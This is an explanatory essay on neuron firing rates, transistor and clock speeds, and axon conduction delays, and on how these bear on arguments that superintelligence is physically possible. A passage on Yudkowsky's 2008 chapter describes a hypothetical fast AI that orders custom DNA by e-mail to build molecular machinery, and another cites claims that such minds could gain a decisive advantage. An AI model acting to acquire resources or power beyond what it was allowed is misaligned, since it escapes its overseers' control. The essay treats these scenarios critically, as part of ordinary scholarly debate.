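# Neuron speeds, transistor speeds and the physical limits of machine intelligence

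## The argument from brain speed to superintelligence

Neurons in the human brain send at most a few hundred pulses a second, along fibres that carry them at up to about 120 metres a second. Transistors switch billions of times a second, and signals in electronics travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others infer from these differences that physics permits a mind far beyond the human one.

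*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. Under this definition, the intellect could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

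### How neurons and chips pass signals

A neuron receives inputs from thousands of other neurons, and each input slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron produces a spike, or action potential. Sodium ions rush in and potassium ions flow out, which triggers the same exchange in the next stretch of membrane. The spike travels this way down the axon, the long fibre that leads away from the cell body, to a synapse, the junction with the next neuron. Most neurons do not touch, so at most synapses the spike releases chemicals (neurotransmitters) that drift across a narrow gap and change the voltage of the receiving cell. Each crossing takes at least half a millisecond, according to The Conversation's *It feels instantaneous, but how long does it really take to think*. Spikes are all much alike, so a neuron signals mainly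 through when and how often it fires.

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one of its three terminals controls whether current flows between the other two. Engineers wire a few transistors into a logic gate, a circuit whose output is on only if, for example, both its inputs are on, and wire gates into circuits that add or move numbers. Outputs take time to settle, and some paths through a circuit take longer than others, so most digital chips use a clock, an electrical signal that rises and falls at fixed intervals. On each cycle, storage cells capture the results of the last step and feed them into the gates for the next. The clock rate is the number of cycles per second. Designers must keep it low enough for the slowest path to settle in time, and because that path runs through many transistors in a row, a single transistor can switch much faster than the clock.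 In the brain, which has no such clock, a neuron fires whenever its inputs push it over the threshold.

### Latency, throughput and serial depth

Latency is the time one operation or message takes. Throughput is the total work done per second across all parallel operations. Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done in sequence because each needs the result of the one before.

A bakery illustrates the difference between serial depth, latency and throughput. A loaf must be mixed, then left to rise, then baked, so its serial depth is three steps. Suppose its latency is three hours. A baker who buys enough bowls and ovens to make a hundred loaves at a time instead of one raises throughput a hundredfold, but each loaf still takes three hours. To shorten that time, the baker would need faster yeast or a hotter oven.

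The brain does a vast number of things at once, but each step is slow, so a quick response can involve only a short chain of steps. In 1998 Bostrom estimated the brain's throughput at roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal. The Conversation notes that a person can form a simple thought and act on it in under 150 milliseconds, as a sprinter does at the starting gun. Crossing a synapse takes at least half a millisecond, so a response that quick can involve at most 300 crossings in a row. The actual number is lower because spikes also need time to travel and muscles need time to respond.

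The claim that a machine could think a million times faster than a person is about latency, or how soon one thought can follow another. Adding processors raises throughput, but whether it also reduces latency depends on the serial depth of thinking, meaning how many steps must happen one after another.

### Two meanings of "bound"

Writers on the limits of intelligence use the word "bound" for a ceiling and also for a floor under that ceiling.

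The ceiling is a limit on what any machine can compute. Bostrom's example was the Bekenstein bound, the maximum information that a given volume can contain with a given amount of energy. A civilisation could not avoid this limit forever by expanding into space. If nothing can travel faster than light, the volume it can reach grows only as the cube of time, so its computing power cannot keep doubling at regular intervals. Such limits also rule out some minds that can be defined mathematically. AIXI, for instance, is a formal recipe for an ideal learner that weighs every computable explanation of what it has observed. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014) points out that the computing power AIXI would need is physically impossible.

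The human brain obeys the laws of physics, so the physical limit on intelligence is no lower than the human level. The computation a brain performs is also enough for human intelligence, so a machine needs no more than that to match it. Bostrom reasoned this way in a 2005 postscript, where he wrote that a successful detailed simulation of the brain would put an upper bound on the computing power that human intelligence requires.

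The brain's existence doesn't show whether greater intelligence is possible, just as a sparrow shows that flight is possible but not whether anything could fly faster. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the speeds of neurons and transistors to argue that intelligence could exceed the brain's.

### The premises

Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. A physical system, the brain, produces human intelligence.
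2. The parts of that system work far below the speeds that physics allows.
3. A faster medium could carry out the same processing.
4. A mind that did this processing much faster, or on a much larger scale, would be a superintelligence.

Therefore superintelligence is physically possible.

The claim that the brain is a physical system (premise 1) means little more than that thought doesn't depend on anything outside physics. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose have suggested that quantum states in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, do some of the brain's high-level work. Bostrom found this implausible and assumed it was false. If it were true, the brain would still be physical, but premise 3 would be harder to defend, because the faster medium would have to reproduce the quantum effects too. Both premises come up again under "The argument from brain emulation".

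How slow the brain's parts are (premise 2) can be measured. The sections "How often neurons fire and how fast transistors switch" and "How fast signals travel, and how large a fast mind can be" compare them with existing electronics, and "The limits that physics sets on computation" compares them with the ultimate physical limits.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. A fast medium might need many steps to reproduce what a slow part does in one. Clock rates exceed the peak firing rates of neurons by a factor of about ten million, so if imitating one spike took ten million clock cycles in a row, a chip would think no faster than a brain. Heat could also rule out the faster medium, since a system that performs more operations per second releases more heat unless each operation uses less energy. "Whether faster components mean faster thinking" covers the number of steps, and "The energy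 cost of running a brain faster" covers the heat.

The step from a fast mind to a superintelligent one (premise 4) is partly a matter of definition. Bostrom's 1998 definition requires an intellect much smarter than the best humans, whereas a sped-up copy of an ordinary person would have ordinary abilities and far more time to use them. Whether that counts as being smarter depends on the task. Extra time helps a lot with checking a long proof, but much less when the thinker lacks the right idea or must wait for an experiment to finish. The phrase "on a much larger scale" raises a similar doubt about whether more computation produces better thinking, which is the subject of the section "Whether more computation means more intelligence". The section "What the speed and physics arguments establish" then combines the four premises.

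The argument concludes only that superintelligence is physically possible, meaning that no law of nature forbids it. A tower ten kilometres high may well be possible in that sense, though nobody is building one. The claim that superintelligence is likely also assumes that people will want to build it and will find a design that works, and the claim that it is coming soon adds a date. Bostrom kept these claims separate. He wrote that studies of physical feasibility show at best "what will happen given that people want it to happen", and not when. His paper laid out a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, but in a 2008 postscript he gave it less than a 50% chance by 2033. In a later article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he thought it almost certain that computers would match the brain's processing power well before 2050. He considered the timing of the software,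 on which component speeds have no bearing, much harder to analyse.

### How the argument developed

The idea that machines could surpass people is older than the comparison of speeds. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list discussions of it going back to Alan Turing in 1950 and the statistician I. J. Good in 1959. In 1965 Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly design better machines. His argument relies on feedback and would hold even if neurons and transistors were equally fast. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished a human-like mind running at high speed from one that is superhuman in a stronger sense, and he doubted that the first would lead to the second. As a neat objection to what is here premise 4, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's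 life.

Bostrom's 1998 paper relied mainly on throughput. He estimated the brain's at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The lower figure came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images. Extrapolating the growth of computing power, Bostrom expected the best supercomputers to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He brought in speed later, arguing that once a human-level AI existed, doubling the speed of its hardware would make it think twice as fast, even with no improvement in its software. After a few doublings, the result would be a "weak superintelligence", an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain but much faster.

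His postscripts complicate both halves of this. In 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, passing Moravec's estimate on schedule, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Computing power at the lower estimate had not been enough. In 2000 he had observed that the Blue Gene design would get its power from massive parallelism, not from dramatically faster processors. Growth of that kind increases throughput, but it makes an AI think faster only to the extent that its work can be split among more processors. The step from "twice the hardware" to "twice the speed of thought" therefore needs a separate argument.

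Yudkowsky (2008) made the comparison of speeds central to the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked how likely it was that AI would cross the distance from an amoeba to a dull human and then stop exactly at the level of a human genius. He answered by looking at the brain's hardware. By his figures, the fastest axons carry signals at 150 metres a second, and each operation at a synapse gives off about 15,000 attojoules of heat (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), while the physical minimum for an irreversible operation at room temperature is about 0.003 attojoules per bit.

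Yudkowsky concluded from this that a brain could run a million times faster than ours without being smaller or colder, and without reversible or quantum computing. The arithmetic supports a factor of that size if one accepts his inputs. Light travels two million times faster than a signal at 150 metres a second, and 15,000 attojoules is five million times the minimum. The energy figure matters because a brain running a million times faster would give off a million times the heat at today's energy per operation, but no more than ours does if each operation used a millionth of the energy. It is disputed whether 15,000 attojoules is a reasonable amount of energy for what a synapse does. The two ratios describe room for improvement, and Yudkowsky offered no design for a machine that would achieve it.

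A year contains about 31.6 million seconds, so at a million-fold speed-up, a year of thought would take about 32 seconds and a thousand years just under nine hours.

Yudkowsky expected readers to object that a fast mind would still have to act through slow hands. He replied that no law of nature requires physical action to take seconds, that molecules interact within trillionths of a second or less, and that the engineer Eric Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators capable of more than a million mechanical operations a second. He asked readers to imagine humanity shut in a box, able to touch the outside world only through a robot arm that moves a few microns a second. People in that position, he argued, would look for the shortest route to faster arms. In his example of such a route, an AI orders custom DNA from laboratories by e-mail and builds up to molecular machinery in about a week,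 which at his speed-up gives the AI about 19,000 years of thought.

The sketch also shows where speed stops helping. The quickest laboratories he mentioned took 72 hours to fill an order, which a mind running a million times faster would experience as more than 8,000 years. It could plan very well in that time, but its project would still have to wait for the parcel, and thinking would not make the parcel arrive sooner. Everything after the first deliveries depends on whether machines like Drexler's can work, which is a separate question from whether a mind can run fast.

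Yudkowsky also distinguished the pace of AI research from the speed of an AI once it exists. Physicists took years to build the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, but the chain reaction inside it ran at the speed of nuclear interactions. The pace of research is therefore no evidence of how fast the resulting mind would run, and it can't be inferred from the speed of transistors.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does everything a human mind does, only much faster. He distinguished it from "quality superintelligence", which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in kind. To support the idea of speed superintelligence, he cited a peak firing rate of about 200 hertz for neurons. The comparison of neuron and transistor speeds bears directly on speed superintelligence, but it supports quality superintelligence only when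 combined with another argument.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the comparison in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this time with a factor of 10,000 on existing chips. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they argue that even without any gain in the quality of thought, physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, if not millions or billions of times, that need no sleep, and that can copy themselves and trade experiences. They add that a strong lead in one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage, and give the example of the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were much the same as those of the people they conquered. That example is about power and does not support the claim that a faster mind is a smarter one.

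Yudkowsky and Soares's 10,000-fold figure is smaller than the million-fold figure of 2008 because they base it on transistors already on sale and allow a thousand transistor operations for every spike. The 2008 figure was based on the speed of light and the thermodynamics of heat. They present the 10,000-fold figure as a statement about what is possible in principle. Existing transistors show the minimum that physics allows, as the brain does in the argument as a whole.

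## How often neurons fire and how fast transistors switch

In a passage of *Superintelligence* reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom compares a peak firing rate of 200 hertz (spikes a second) for neurons with a microprocessor running at about 2 gigahertz (2 billion cycles a second), a ratio of ten million. Both numbers are reasonable, but others would be too. A neuron's speed can be given as its peak firing rate or its much lower average rate, and a chip's as its switching time, gate delay or clock rate. The ratio ranges from a million to a billion, depending on which measures are compared.

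### What caps the firing rate

A neuron cannot fire again immediately because its sodium channels need time to recover. These channels are proteins in the cell membrane that open when the voltage rises, let sodium in for under a millisecond and then block themselves. They unblock only after potassium flows out and brings the voltage back down. For the first 1 to 2 milliseconds, no input can trigger another spike, however strong (the absolute refractory period). For a few milliseconds more, only an unusually strong input can (the relative refractory period). AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans*, a review by a group that researches the future of AI, infers a ceiling of 250 to 1,000 spikes a second. The higher figure is based on a gap of 1 millisecond between spikes, and the lower on a gap of 4 milliseconds, by which time all the channels have recovered.

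Ordinary cortical neurons rarely get near that ceiling. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites recordings from monkeys in which neurons involved in a task briefly reached up to 100 spikes a second. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex and hippocampus, sometimes fire a few spikes in a faster burst. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) puts the gap between spikes in a hippocampal burst at about 5 milliseconds, which is a rate of about 200 spikes a second during the burst.

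Fast-spiking interneurons, which inhibit their neighbours, have potassium channels that open and close very quickly. This cuts each spike short and lets the sodium channels recover sooner, so these cells can sustain several hundred spikes a second. The fastest known neurons fire about a thousand times a second or more. Mossy fibres, which carry signals into the cerebellum, can reach this rate in short bursts, and the cells that time the electric discharge of some South American knifefish fire at about this rate day and night.

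A peak firing rate of 200 hertz is reasonable for an ordinary cortical neuron but too low for specialised ones. The figure circulated for years with little support. Bostrom used 100 signals a second in 1998, and Yudkowsky gave 200 hertz as the maximum for neurons in his 2007 essay *Cached Thoughts*. AI Impacts found ranges of under 1 to 200 hertz on popular websites that cited no references, and gave them little weight. The burst recordings are better evidence for the 200 hertz figure than those websites.

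### The average rate

Spikes use a lot of energy, so the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. Lennie used this limit to estimate the average firing rate in the human cortex. He estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, about half of them for the spike's effects at the receiving synapses. He then calculated how much ATP the cortex makes from the glucose it burns, and subtracted the amount it uses for general upkeep and for holding resting cells at their normal voltage. The remainder is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, or one every six seconds. When he chose extreme values for his inputs, all of which raised the estimate, it reached only 0.94 spikes a second.

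By the same calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. A brain performing active tasks uses just 5% more energy than a resting one, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), so neurons have to share a nearly fixed energy budget. If a strong signal is 10 spikes within 200 milliseconds, Lennie's budget lets one cortical neuron in 312 send one at any moment, provided the rest stay silent.

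Lennie took his method from Attwell and Laughlin, who in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001) added up the energy used for signalling in rodents. They assumed an average of 4 spikes a second rather than deriving it from the budget. At that rate, their budget gives a neocortical energy use of 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, close to the measured range of 33 to 50 in BioNumbers' *Brain energy usage*. Lennie's estimate for humans is lower because, by his numbers, a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in human cortex as in rat cortex, while human cortex burns glucose at a third of the rate.

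Both budgets overstated the energy needed to send a spike. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) reported that a spike in a cortical pyramidal cell lets in only 24% more sodium than the theoretical minimum. Attwell and Laughlin had assumed 300% more, a figure from the squid giant axon. Correcting Lennie's budget would raise his average firing rate from 0.16 to a little over 0.2 spikes per second, which is still very low.

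Direct recordings give higher averages. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, recorded 145 neurons in awake rats. Metal electrodes tend to find neurons that fire often, so they used a glass pipette pressed against each cell, which also detects quiet neurons. Without sound, the median rate was 2.8 spikes a second and the mean was 4.9. About 16% of the neurons produced half of all spikes. Sounds drove fewer than 5% of neurons above 20 spikes a second at any instant. In humans, *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* reports a median of 2.0 spikes a second from 1,854 recordings in patients navigating a virtual environment, though some of those recordings combined several cells.

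AI Impacts estimates that neurons in the human brain fire 0.1 to 2 times a second on average. It gets this range partly by dividing recorded rates by ten, on the assumption that about 90% of neurons are too quiet for electrodes to detect. That proportion comes from *How silent is the brain* (2006), and later recordings do not support it. Levenstein and Okun cite one in which only 14 of 106 neurons, about 13%, fired less than once every hundred seconds. If the quiet share is that small, dividing by ten is too much, and the upper part of the range is more likely than the lower. The energy estimates still make an average far above 2 spikes a second improbable for human cortex.

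Most neurons are silent at most moments because their excitatory and inhibitory inputs nearly cancel. As Levenstein and Okun explain, the voltage hovers below the threshold, and the neuron spikes when a chance fluctuation carries it over. Neurons can fire faster than their average rate. In the rat recordings, the shortest gap between two spikes was 4 milliseconds in the median neuron, equivalent to 250 hertz, so the low average is due to weak input, not a slow mechanism. According to Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*, a neuron that averages 1 hertz is spiking for about one millisecond in every thousand.

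### Transistors, gates and clocks

A single transistor in a modern chip switches in about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. A logic gate takes on the order of ten picoseconds because its transistors have to charge the output wire and the inputs of the gates it connects to. A clock cycle is longer still because a signal may have to pass through about twenty gates in a row. Twenty delays of ten picoseconds add up to 200 picoseconds, which corresponds to a clock rate of 5 gigahertz.

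Clock rates rose a few hundredfold between the early 1980s and 2004, when Intel sold a 3.8 gigahertz Pentium 4 processor and cancelled a 4 gigahertz version. They have risen little since. AMD's 2024 desktop processor, the Ryzen 9 9950X, reaches 5.7 gigahertz. AI accelerators, which are chips specialised for neural network arithmetic, run more slowly but do far more calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 (2022) and B200 (2024) both have maximum clock rates just under 2 gigahertz.

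The main reason is heat. The energy a transistor uses to switch is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise its voltage) and to the square of the voltage. If engineers halve every dimension of a transistor and halve the voltage, the capacitance also halves, so each switch takes an eighth of the energy. The clock can then run twice as fast, so each transistor uses a quarter of the power. Four times as many transistors fit on the same area, so the chip gives off no more heat per square millimetre. Chipmakers scaled transistors this way for about three decades.

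Dennard scaling failed when engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and at room temperature the leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts that engineers lower the threshold voltage at which it turns on. By the mid-2000s the leakage was too large to lower the threshold further, and supply voltages levelled off at around 1 volt. At a constant voltage, halving the dimensions and doubling the clock speed quadruples the heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors but used the gain to add more processor cores.

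By 2004, when clock speeds stalled, the insulating layer under a transistor's gate was only a few atoms thick, and a layer that thin leaks current, which again produces heat. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* instead attributes the stall to the gates themselves, which it says are now a single molecule wide and cannot get narrower. That can't be the reason, since the same article expects gates to keep shrinking until about 2030.

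### Which numbers to compare

The table works out the ratio for several pairings, using round figures.

| In the brain | In a chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of an ordinary neuron, 200 Hz | Clock rate, 2 GHz | 10 million |
| Peak rate of the fastest neurons, 1 kHz | Clock rate, 1 GHz | 1 million |
| Average firing rate, 1 Hz | Average switching rate of a transistor, 1 GHz | 1 billion |
| Duration of a spike, 1 millisecond | Switching time of a transistor, 1 picosecond | 1 billion |
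| One neural step, 10 milliseconds | One clock cycle at 2 GHz, 0.5 nanoseconds | 20 million |

The million-fold ratio comes from *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay arguing that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency. The essay also estimates that about half the transistors in a graphics processor switch in each cycle, which gives the average switching rate in the table.

For the speed of thought, one neural step is the closest match to one clock cycle. A clock cycle is the shortest time in which one of a chip's results can build on another. A neural step is the time from when a neuron receives its inputs to when its spike affects the next neuron. In the cortex this takes roughly 10 milliseconds, including the time for the neuron to reach its firing threshold and for the signal to travel along the axon and cross the synapse.

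Comparing average firing and switching rates shows how busy neurons and transistors are, not how quickly they respond. A neuron that fires once a second on average may still respond to a strong input within a few milliseconds. Comparing a spike with the switching of one transistor is also misleading, because a spike depends on thousands of inputs, while a transistor responds to one. Bostrom's figure of ten million is close to the 20 million for steps only because the shortest gap between an ordinary neuron's spikes is about as long as a neural step.

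### The hundred-step rule

In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard noted that people carry out complex behaviours in a few hundred milliseconds. A neuron needs a few milliseconds per step, so they concluded that such a behaviour must take fewer than a hundred steps. They were arguing against the idea that the mind works like an ordinary computer program, which may run millions of instructions one after another. Bostrom applies the limit to anything the brain does in under a second and adds that the true number may be only a few dozen.

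In *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System* (1996), Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot tested how quickly people can take in a complex scene. They showed volunteers photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to release a button if a picture contained an animal. The volunteers had not seen the pictures before and did not know what kind of animal to expect, yet they answered correctly about 94% of the time. Their brain activity, recorded by electrodes on the scalp, began to differ between pictures with and without animals about 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

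A signal from the eye passes through roughly ten stages of processing to reach the areas that recognise objects, which leaves about 15 milliseconds for each. A neuron firing at 100 spikes a second produces one or two spikes in that time, so each stage must pass on its result before any cell has fired a long series. The experiment is less direct evidence of when recognition is complete, because some of the early difference may come from simple visual features that are more common in pictures of animals, and the volunteers took a few hundred milliseconds more to respond.

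The rule limits only the number of steps per second, so a person can carry out a long sequential calculation, but slowly. At 10 milliseconds per step, an hour allows 360,000 steps. A million dependent steps would take almost three hours, whereas a 2 gigahertz chip that completed one per cycle would need half a millisecond. Bostrom considers this an advantage for machines because many important algorithms are hard to split into parallel parts. The advantage is largest for arithmetic and formal search, which computers already do much faster than people. The brain's method for tasks like recognising an animal evidently needs few steps.

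### Whether a spike is a single step

The hundred-step rule treats a neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and either fires or doesn't. If a neuron does more than that, a hundred neural steps could amount to far more than a hundred steps on a chip.

The exact time of a spike can carry information. For *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons* (1995), Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski injected currents into neurons in slices of rat cortex. Under a steady current, the spike times drifted between trials. When the current fluctuated like natural input, the neurons repeated their spikes to within about a millisecond. If a spike can fall in any of ten distinguishable milliseconds, its timing can carry up to 3.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of ten). Precise timing in a slice does not prove that other neurons use it, but some circuits clearly do. Barn owls locate prey by comparing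 when sounds reach the two ears, and they detect differences of around ten microseconds.

In other cases, the meaningful signal may be longer than a spike. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* mentions a proposal that short bursts carry more information than single spikes. If a neuron responds only after a burst, each step takes longer, which leaves time for even fewer than a hundred steps.

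Neurons also compute within their dendrites, the branches that receive most of their inputs. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can set off a local spike there, so the cell does more than add up its inputs. Albert Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded from surgically removed human cortical tissue and found dendritic spikes that were strongest at moderate input and weaker when input was stronger. In a model of such a cell, this allowed one neuron to respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, a task that researchers had thought required a multilayer network.

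David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much such effects add in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They built a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from rat cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its spikes to the nearest millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers, but a single hidden layer was enough after the researchers removed from the simulation one type of receptor that makes dendrites respond nonlinearly.

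Their result allows a rough estimate of how much faster than a neuron a chip could be. Suppose the chip needs eight layers to reproduce the neuron and spends 100 clock cycles on each, though the 100 is a guess. At 2 gigahertz, those 800 cycles take 0.4 microseconds and reproduce one millisecond of the neuron's activity. The chip is then 2,500 times faster than the neuron, rather than ten million times, which is a quarter of the 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. This estimate assumes that the chip has enough circuits to handle every neuron at once and receives all their inputs on time. But thinking may not depend on everything a neuron does, and a machine that reproduced only what matters could need fewer layers. Nobody yet knows how much of the dendrites' activity matters.

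## How fast signals travel, and how large a fast mind can be

A spike often takes 20 milliseconds or more to travel between distant parts of the human brain. Electronic signals travel millions of times faster. A machine could therefore be far larger than a brain and still work as one unit, or be about the size of a brain and work far faster. It cannot have both advantages in full, because signals take longer to cross a larger machine.

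### How a spike travels along an axon

A spike advances because current from one stretch of the axon spreads along the inside and sets off the next. Its speed depends on how far ahead the current can charge the membrane in a given time. The amount of membrane to charge grows in proportion to the axon's diameter, but the core's conductance grows with the square of the diameter. The speed in a bare axon therefore grows with the square root of its diameter, so the axon must be four times as thick to carry spikes twice as fast.

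The bare axon that triggers a squid's escape jet is about half a millimetre thick and carries spikes at about 25 metres a second. Speed in a bare axon rises with the square root of its thickness, so an axon half a micrometre thick would carry spikes at 0.8 metres a second, and an axon would need to be more than a centimetre thick to reach 120 metres a second.

Vertebrates get much higher speeds from thin fibres with myelin, a fatty sheath that helper cells wrap around the axon in many layers. Myelin stops current from leaking out through the membrane and reduces the charge needed to change the voltage across it. The sheath has short gaps, the nodes of Ranvier, where the sodium channels are concentrated. Current from one node quickly charges the next, which produces the spike again.

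Thicker fibres have their nodes further apart, but a spike takes about the same time to get from one node to the next, so speed grows in proportion to diameter. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* (Liewald, Miller and colleagues, 2014) cites a speed of about 50 metres a second for fibres 10 micrometres thick in the nerves of cats. The nodes of such a fibre are about a millimetre apart, so the spike takes about 20 microseconds to travel between them. The thickest fibres in the body's nerves, which are about 20 micrometres across, reach the top speed of 120 metres a second.

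### Speeds within the brain

Few axons in the cortex are nearly that thick. Liewald and colleagues used an electron microscope to measure myelinated axons from three human brains, in bundles that connect distant regions. The average diameter was below 1 micrometre in nearly every sample. The thickest axon they found, which they had to search for, measured 9 micrometres. At the cat nerves' ratio of 5 metres a second per micrometre, an axon 0.6 micrometres thick would carry spikes at about 3 metres a second.

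Direct measurements in living people give similar speeds. Van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, studied 74 people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of the brain before surgery. They sent a pulse of current into one area, timed the first response in another and divided the length of the connecting fibres by the delay. In adults, signals travelled at about 3 to 6 metres a second in long bundles of fibres and at 2 to 3 between neighbouring folds of the cortex. Typical delays were 20 to 30 milliseconds for both. The speed in the long bundles roughly doubled between childhood and adulthood. These figures somewhat understate the speed along the axons, because the delay includes the time taken to cross synapses.

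Signals between the two hemispheres travel through the corpus callosum, a bundle of more than 200 million fibres. Ringo and colleagues (1994), in *Time is of the essence*, calculated that a myelinated fibre of average size takes over 25 milliseconds to carry a signal from one temporal lobe to the other. Caminiti, Carducci and colleagues (2013), in *Diameter, length, speed, and conduction delay of callosal axons*, found that delays were shortest between areas that handle movement and touch, and longer between temporal, parietal and visual areas.

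Bare axons within the cortex are slower still. *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation* reports that when a mouse's paw was stimulated, activity took 10 milliseconds to spread from the touch area to the neighbouring movement area, an effective speed of 0.14 metres a second, including delays at synapses. Such low speeds matter less over short distances. AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain* estimates that about 80% of the brain's 850,000 kilometres of wiring is local connections averaging 0.68 millimetres. At 0.2 metres a second, a signal covers that distance in 3.4 milliseconds.

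### How delay limits large brains

Signals have farther to travel in a larger brain. Thicker axons would compensate by carrying signals faster, but they take up more space, which pushes the parts of the brain further apart and lengthens the axons again. Doubling the diameter of a myelinated axon doubles its speed but quadruples its volume.

Signals take longer to travel down the limbs of larger animals because their nerves are not fast enough to make up for the extra length. An elephant's nerves carry signals at about 70 metres a second and a shrew's at about 42, according to *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. A signal therefore takes 43 milliseconds to travel down an elephant's 3-metre leg, but only 0.7 milliseconds to travel down a shrew's 3-centimetre leg. In *Scaling of sensorimotor control*, More and colleagues (2010) calculated what the elephant would need to match the shrew in both signal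 travel time and fineness of control. Each axon would need 100 times the diameter, and therefore 10,000 times the cross-section, and the nerve would need a million times as many axons to serve the larger body. The nerve's total cross-section would be ten billion times that of the shrew's, which would make it 100,000 times as thick, or 30 metres compared with 0.3 millimetres.

As a compromise, brains have a few thick axons, while most are thin. *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling* (Wang, Shultz and colleagues, 2008) compared mammals from shrews to whales and concluded that the thickest cortical axons widen enough in larger brains to keep the fastest crossing time at 1 to 5 milliseconds. *The corpus callosum in primates* (Phillips, Stimpson and colleagues, 2015) found that thicker axons only partly offset the longer distances. Across 14 primate species whose brains differed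 up to 97-fold in mass, it estimated crossing times between the hemispheres of 3 to 9 milliseconds for axons near the top of the size range, and 11 to 38 milliseconds for the median axon.

Humans seem to have gained brain volume without gaining thicker axons. *Evolution amplified processing with temporally dispersed slow neuronal connectivity in primates* (2009) reports that axons in the corpus callosum are slightly thicker in chimpanzees than in macaques, but no thicker in humans than in chimpanzees. A human brain has about three and a half times the volume of a chimpanzee's, so it is about 50% wider, and signals in equally thick axons should take about 50% longer to cross it.

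Some measurements appear to contradict this. *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities*, a study of rats, reports that crossing times measured in humans by magnetic stimulation are comparable to the rat figure of around 8 milliseconds. Such measurements probably reflect the fastest axons. Liewald and colleagues warn that electrical recordings tend to miss slow fibres. Magnetic stimulation also usually targets the motor cortex, where human delays are shortest.

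Ringo and colleagues proposed that the hemispheres specialise because signals take so long to cross between them. A single crossing of 25 milliseconds may be tolerable, but a computation that needed ten crossings in a row would take at least a quarter of a second. The brain can avoid this delay by keeping all the neurons for a fast, detailed task in one hemisphere. If they are right, elephants and whales, which have larger brains than ours, should also show strong specialisation. The data on axon diameters support the premise that crossings are slow, but they don't show that slow crossings caused the specialisation.

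Slow axons may also be useful. Liewald and colleagues point out that a neuron whose inputs arrive with different delays can recognise patterns spread over time, such as the difference between the sounds "b" and "p". In one theory, the left hemisphere handles speech because its axons are slower on average. In one of the three brains the team examined, axons in a major bundle were thinner on the left than on the right, but the other two showed no significant difference.

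### Signals in wires and fibre

Light travels at 300 million metres a second in a vacuum and at about two-thirds of that speed in ordinary glass fibre. An electrical signal in a cable or on a circuit board travels at roughly half to four-fifths of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal is a change in the electric field that travels as a wave, while the electrons it pushes drift along the wire very slowly.

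Light in a vacuum travels 2.5 million times faster than the fastest nerve signals. Long axons in the human cortex typically carry signals at 5 metres a second, and light is about 60 million times faster than that.

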